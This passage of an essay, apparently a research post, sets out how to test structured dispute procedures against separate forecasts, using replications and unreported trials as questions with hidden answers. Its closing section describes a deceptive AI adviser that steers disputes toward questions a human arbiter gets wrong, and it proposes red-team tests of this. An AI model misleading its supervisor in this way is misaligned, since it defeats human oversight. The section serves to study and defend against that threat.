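Forecasts based on the opening statements alone may be hard to improve on. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed experiments and forecast their results. An AI reader who saw only the source paper and the written plans forecast about as well as the agent; their Brier scores differed by 0.006, which is within the margin of error. The average of six such readers scored 0.179 and the agent scored 0.192 (lower is better).

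To test Christiano's hope about intuitions, Alice and Bob also answer new questions alone, before and after the trial. Some questions should depend on the same intuitions as their disputes, and others should be unrelated, to catch people who are just trying harder. Alice should also predict Judy's answers to a few of the new questions. If she gets better at predicting Judy's answers but not the outcomes, she has learned Judy's opinions.

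Finally, the researchers record the hours spent, including training and Judy's time. If asking two more people for a quick opinion improves the average as much as a day of structured argument, most users should do that instead.

### Why agreement can't count as success

Pairs of people chosen because they disagree will tend to give closer answers when asked again, even if nothing happened in between, because some of the original gap was due to chance. Many procedures can also produce agreement without improving anyone's judgement.

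On one set of tasks, Ning and colleagues found that explanations made a model's forecasts more consistent but hardly more accurate. They asked the same model for each forecast twice and measured how far apart its two answers were. Giving it an explanation of the experiment brought the answers 64% closer together, and an explanation borrowed from another run of the same experiment brought them 59% closer. The average error was 0.0206 with no explanation, 0.0204 with the right one, and 0.0202 with the borrowed one. When a second model repeated the forecasts, its answers also came closer together, but its error rose from 0.018 to 0.020. These results come from comparing a model's answers with each other, not from a dispute between two parties, and on another set of tasks the explanations did not reliably bring the answers together. But the same thing could easily happen with people, because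 a shared explanation gives everyone the same number to start from, whether or not it is accurate.

Agreement with experts can mislead in the same way. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) built three AI systems to predict how experts would judge published findings. The systems matched the general pattern of the experts' judgements modestly well, but couldn't predict which findings would hold up.

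Researchers should still record agreement, since a committee that has to act together may value it for its own sake. They should also let people continue to disagree. The repliCATS project, which collects group judgements about published research, does this by using a formula to combine people's private estimates. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* explains that this approach aims to limit groupthink and that nobody has to accept a joint answer.

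### Disputes with hidden answers

The trial needs questions that informed people disagree about and that can be answered within a few years without consulting Judy. One good source is replication, in which researchers repeat a published study with new data to see whether the result holds. Several projects have already used replication results to score structured discussion.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, put 25 people, mostly early-career psychologists, into five groups to judge 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. For each claim, participants read about the study and made a private estimate, saw the others' anonymous estimates and reasons, talked for about 15 minutes, and then estimated again in private.

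The average participant's Brier score fell by 0.03 after the discussion. Some of this could come from people moving towards their group's average, but the raw changes suggest that this wasn't the only cause. Of 625 estimates, 254 moved towards the truth by an average of 13 points, and 121 moved away from it by an average of 11. The overall average therefore moved about 3 points towards the truth. It wouldn't have moved at all if everyone had gone the same fraction of the way to their group's average.

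This is encouraging, but no group spent the extra 15 minutes thinking alone. Some participants may also have known the answers. Wintle and colleagues removed ten claims that had been in the news and asked anyone who was confident of an outcome to stay out of the discussion. However, these participants' anonymous estimates could still have influenced the others.

A later study using the same process, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), found that accuracy barely changed after discussion. It scored beginners' and more experienced researchers' estimates for 29 claims against new replications, defining accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the estimate and the outcome. Accuracy rose from 0.535 to 0.544 in groups of beginners and fell from 0.569 to 0.564 in experienced groups. The beginners changed their estimates more than the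 experienced participants did and ended up giving narrower ranges, so they had become more confident even though their accuracy had barely improved.

Scoring such a trial by the distance between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration, which the Brier score does not. Since 19 of the 29 claims replicated, someone who gave every claim a 100% chance would have scored 0.655 on this measure, better than any of the groups.

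Betting is another alternative to discussion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares repliCATS groups with prediction markets on the same collection of 3,000 papers. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, both methods would rank the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time. The markets' estimated probability of replication was on the correct side of 50% for 73% of claims, and the groups' for 68%. But only 37 of the papers had a suitable replication to score against, so a difference of 5 percentage points is about two papers.

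#### Too few answers, and too many definitions

Replications are scarce because they are expensive. Those papers came from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to The New York Times (2026), it began in 2019, grew to include 865 researchers, and replicated 164 studies, far fewer than the several hundred independent outcomes a forecasting trial may need. Participants are easier to find. A SIPS (2025) conference abstract describes an exercise in which about 3,800 psychology students at the University of Melbourne used structured deliberation to judge published studies.

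The researchers also have to define success in advance. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which reports SCORE's replications, used thirteen methods of deciding whether a study had replicated. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the method. Alice might believe that a finding is real but exaggerated, while Bob believes it is false. The same replication would support Alice under some definitions and Bob under others.

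When a trial has few outcomes, or most of them go the same way, a procedure can seem to improve accuracy just by making people more optimistic or pessimistic. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts forecast five replications, all of which failed. Their average Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. A procedure that simply lowered everyone's forecasts would have seemed very effective on those five studies. To guard against this, the trial should include a baseline that gives every claim the usual success rate, and should check that people give higher probabilities to the claims that succeed than to those that fail.

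#### Trials that haven't reported

Many researchers publish a plan for a trial before they collect the data, and the results may follow years later. These trials provide a much larger supply of questions with hidden answers. They also involve real disputes, because the person running a trial often expects the intervention to work and a rival may not.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, shows how to turn such plans into questions. An AI model read the plans for 39 economics papers, mostly on randomized experiments, and wrote 14,103 questions about the results, which it had not seen. Most had no clear answer in the finished paper. After checking that each question matched a reported result, and that nobody had published findings from the study too early, Vivalt had 1,459 usable questions from 36 papers. Because results within a paper are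 closely related, and a few papers account for much of the forecasting error, the sample for Alice and Bob's purposes is closer to 36 than to 1,459.

The trial should also compare the procedure's accuracy with that of the AI forecasts. On the 21 most recent papers, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers and 0.040 for predicting no effect. If a pair of experts with an arbiter and 18 hours can't improve on a model that takes minutes, few people would have a reason to use the procedure, even if it beats averaging. The trial would also need a rule about whether disputants may consult such a model, because if all the pairs copied its answer, results would differ very little between arms.

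Another problem is that scoring forecasts only for trials that report early could favour optimists. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the researchers waited until 100 trials had reported their main result. They warn that trials that report late may have run into problems, or been slower to publish because the results were negative.

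### From easy questions to distant ones

A trial on this scale should start with questions that are inexpensive to test and spend more only if the results justify it. Researchers can use a pilot with AI disputants to find confusing instructions before any people take part. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) offers one example of a setup, in which each model reads two others' forecasts and reasons, then reconsiders its own forecast, and is explicitly told not to feel obliged to change it. Researchers can use such a pilot to improve the rules, but they shouldn't use it to decide whether the procedure works for people.

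#### Stage one: answerable questions

People then try all five arms on questions whose answers are already known but hard to look up, such as questions that ask for estimates or concern passages from unfamiliar stories. The researchers decide in advance how many disputes to include and how small an improvement over separate answers would still be worth having. A threshold of 0.01 in the Brier score would be reasonable.

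The researchers check the results once, halfway through, and stop if the upper end of the margin of error is below 0.01. They don't stop early for a positive result, because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. When there is no real effect, someone who tests at the usual 5% level after every fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, will get a false positive about 14% of the time.

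Christiano could object that his procedure is meant for questions where intuition matters, so failing on easy ones proves little. This objection is fair if he makes it beforehand. Before stage one, the procedure's advocates should say which results would persuade them to give it up. These might include pairs being unable to identify their most significant disagreement, or arbiters ruling no better than chance.

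#### Stage two: expert disputes

The procedures that pass the first stage are then tested on replications and unreported trials, with participants who know the subject. The researchers can drop the weaker arms, but must keep the one in which people answer separately. They stop when a fixed number of outcomes have arrived or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. If the date comes first, they report that the trial was too small to be conclusive.

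A dispute procedure should have to repeat its success on a second batch of questions from a different source before the evidence counts as adequate. In a competition run by the Center for Open Science (COS), teams built AI systems to predict whether research claims would replicate. COS's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares the teams' best entries with a baseline Brier score of 0.25. No team beat the baseline in the first round. All 15 did in the second, but only 8 of 15 did in the third, when the claims came from a different project. The third round had only 41 claims, so some of the decline may be chance. Still, had the competition ended after the second round, the methods would have looked more reliable than they were.

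#### Stage three: long-range forecasts

Some disputes, such as those about takeoff speeds or the effects of new policies, cannot be scored until the outcome is known. Each pair records its forecasts and the rules for deciding the outcome, and nobody may change either afterwards. No statistical rule can shorten the wait. The researchers stop recruiting when they have the planned number of disputes and score them on dates fixed at the start.

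Somebody also has to be responsible for the scoring. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a 2020 study that named ten research areas expected to grow exceptionally fast after 2018 and promised to score them once data through 2021 were available. *Sealed bets* reports that a search found no such scoring. A trial with a ten-year horizon should set aside money for scoring at the start and name an organisation to publish the scores even if the original researchers lose interest.

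### Results that would count against the procedure

Failing to find a benefit, especially in a small trial, is not the same as finding that there isn't one. Ning and colleagues deal with this by fixing in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference, and requiring the whole margin of error to fall inside that range. With such a rule, several results would be bad news:

- The full procedure improves on separate answers by less than 0.01, and the margin of error rules out anything larger. It isn't worth 18 hours for the sake of accuracy.
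- The full procedure beats free discussion but not separate answers. Structure then only repairs some of the harm done by talking.
- Alice and Bob end up closer together and more confident, but no more accurate. This would be worse than no effect, since they will act on their confidence.
- They improve on the questions they discussed but not on related new ones, even after months of practice. The procedure might still be useful, but Christiano would be wrong about where most of the benefit lies.
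- Onlookers who read the full record do worse than those who read only the opening statements. Publishing the record would then mislead people.

Some results would count against one ingredient only. If decomposition alone does as well as the full procedure, users can dispense with Judy.

### How much evidence each use needs

#### A private conversation

Two colleagues who disagree about which supplier to choose don't need to wait for such evidence before trying a technique. Suppose it takes each of them an extra half hour, which costs $40 in total, and the right choice is worth $2,000 more than the wrong one. If the technique has a one-in-twenty chance of turning the wrong choice into the right one, it is worth $100 on average. A sensible idea and a few good reports may be enough to justify trying it, especially since they can stop using it if they dislike it.

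The weak point in this argument is the one-in-twenty chance, which nobody has measured. The colleagues could also spend the hour calling a former customer of each supplier, which might help more. Learning the technique may also take much more effort than using it.

False confidence is the larger harm. Suppose the right probability is 70%, and a persuasive conversation leaves Alice at 95%. Her expected Brier score gets worse by 0.25², or about 0.06. If one user in seven made this mistake and the other six each improved by 0.01, the technique would do slightly more harm than good, yet most of its users would sincerely recommend it. Discussion can narrow people's ranges without making their estimates much better, as it did for beginners in the study of COVID-19 preprints.

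Weak evidence can justify trying a technique, but not trusting an answer more because the technique produced it. The colleagues can protect themselves by writing down separate answers before they talk. They should use any new fact the conversation produces, but if it produces only a feeling that the matter is settled, they can still take the midpoint of their original answers.

#### An institution's decisions

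A research funder or hospital applies a procedure to hundreds of cases, often involving people who had no say in choosing it. Small harms add up across those cases, and rules are hard to remove once staff have been trained in them. Such an institution should want stage-two evidence from disputes like its own before making the procedure compulsory.

An organization can also produce some of that evidence cheaply. A funder whose reviewers disagree about 200 applications a year could randomly assign half of them to the new procedure and average the reviewers' scores for the rest. To learn anything about accuracy, it would have to fund some applications that each method rejects, because it can't otherwise see how they turn out. If it won't do that, it can still compare the hours spent and complaints received under each method, but it shouldn't claim that its decisions have become more accurate.

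#### Supervising AI systems that may deceive

In the five-arm trial, Alice and Bob both want to find the answer, so the trial has a limitation: results from honest disputants provide little reassurance about an AI system that benefits from misleading its supervisor. Judy already has to decide whether Bob is reporting his evidence selectively, and that gets harder when an AI adviser has read everything relevant and she has read almost none of it.

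A dishonest adviser can steer disputes towards the questions the arbiter gets wrong, so average accuracy is the wrong standard. Researchers should pay skilled people, and train AI systems, to get false answers past the arbiter. They should then report how often the most successful person or system does so on the questions where that adviser succeeds most, and repeat the test whenever the AI systems become more capable.

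It also takes many attempts to show that a procedure rarely fails. If attackers fail 300 times in a row, their true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attacks in a row, and the result applies only to the attackers who took part. A supervisor can tolerate a higher rate if other safeguards would catch the mistake, and if a wrong ruling can be reversed.

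*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that only experiments on people can resolve uncertainties about human reasoning and bias. Experiments on a procedure for resolving disagreements have to show both that it helps honest people and that it still works when one side is trying to defeat it.
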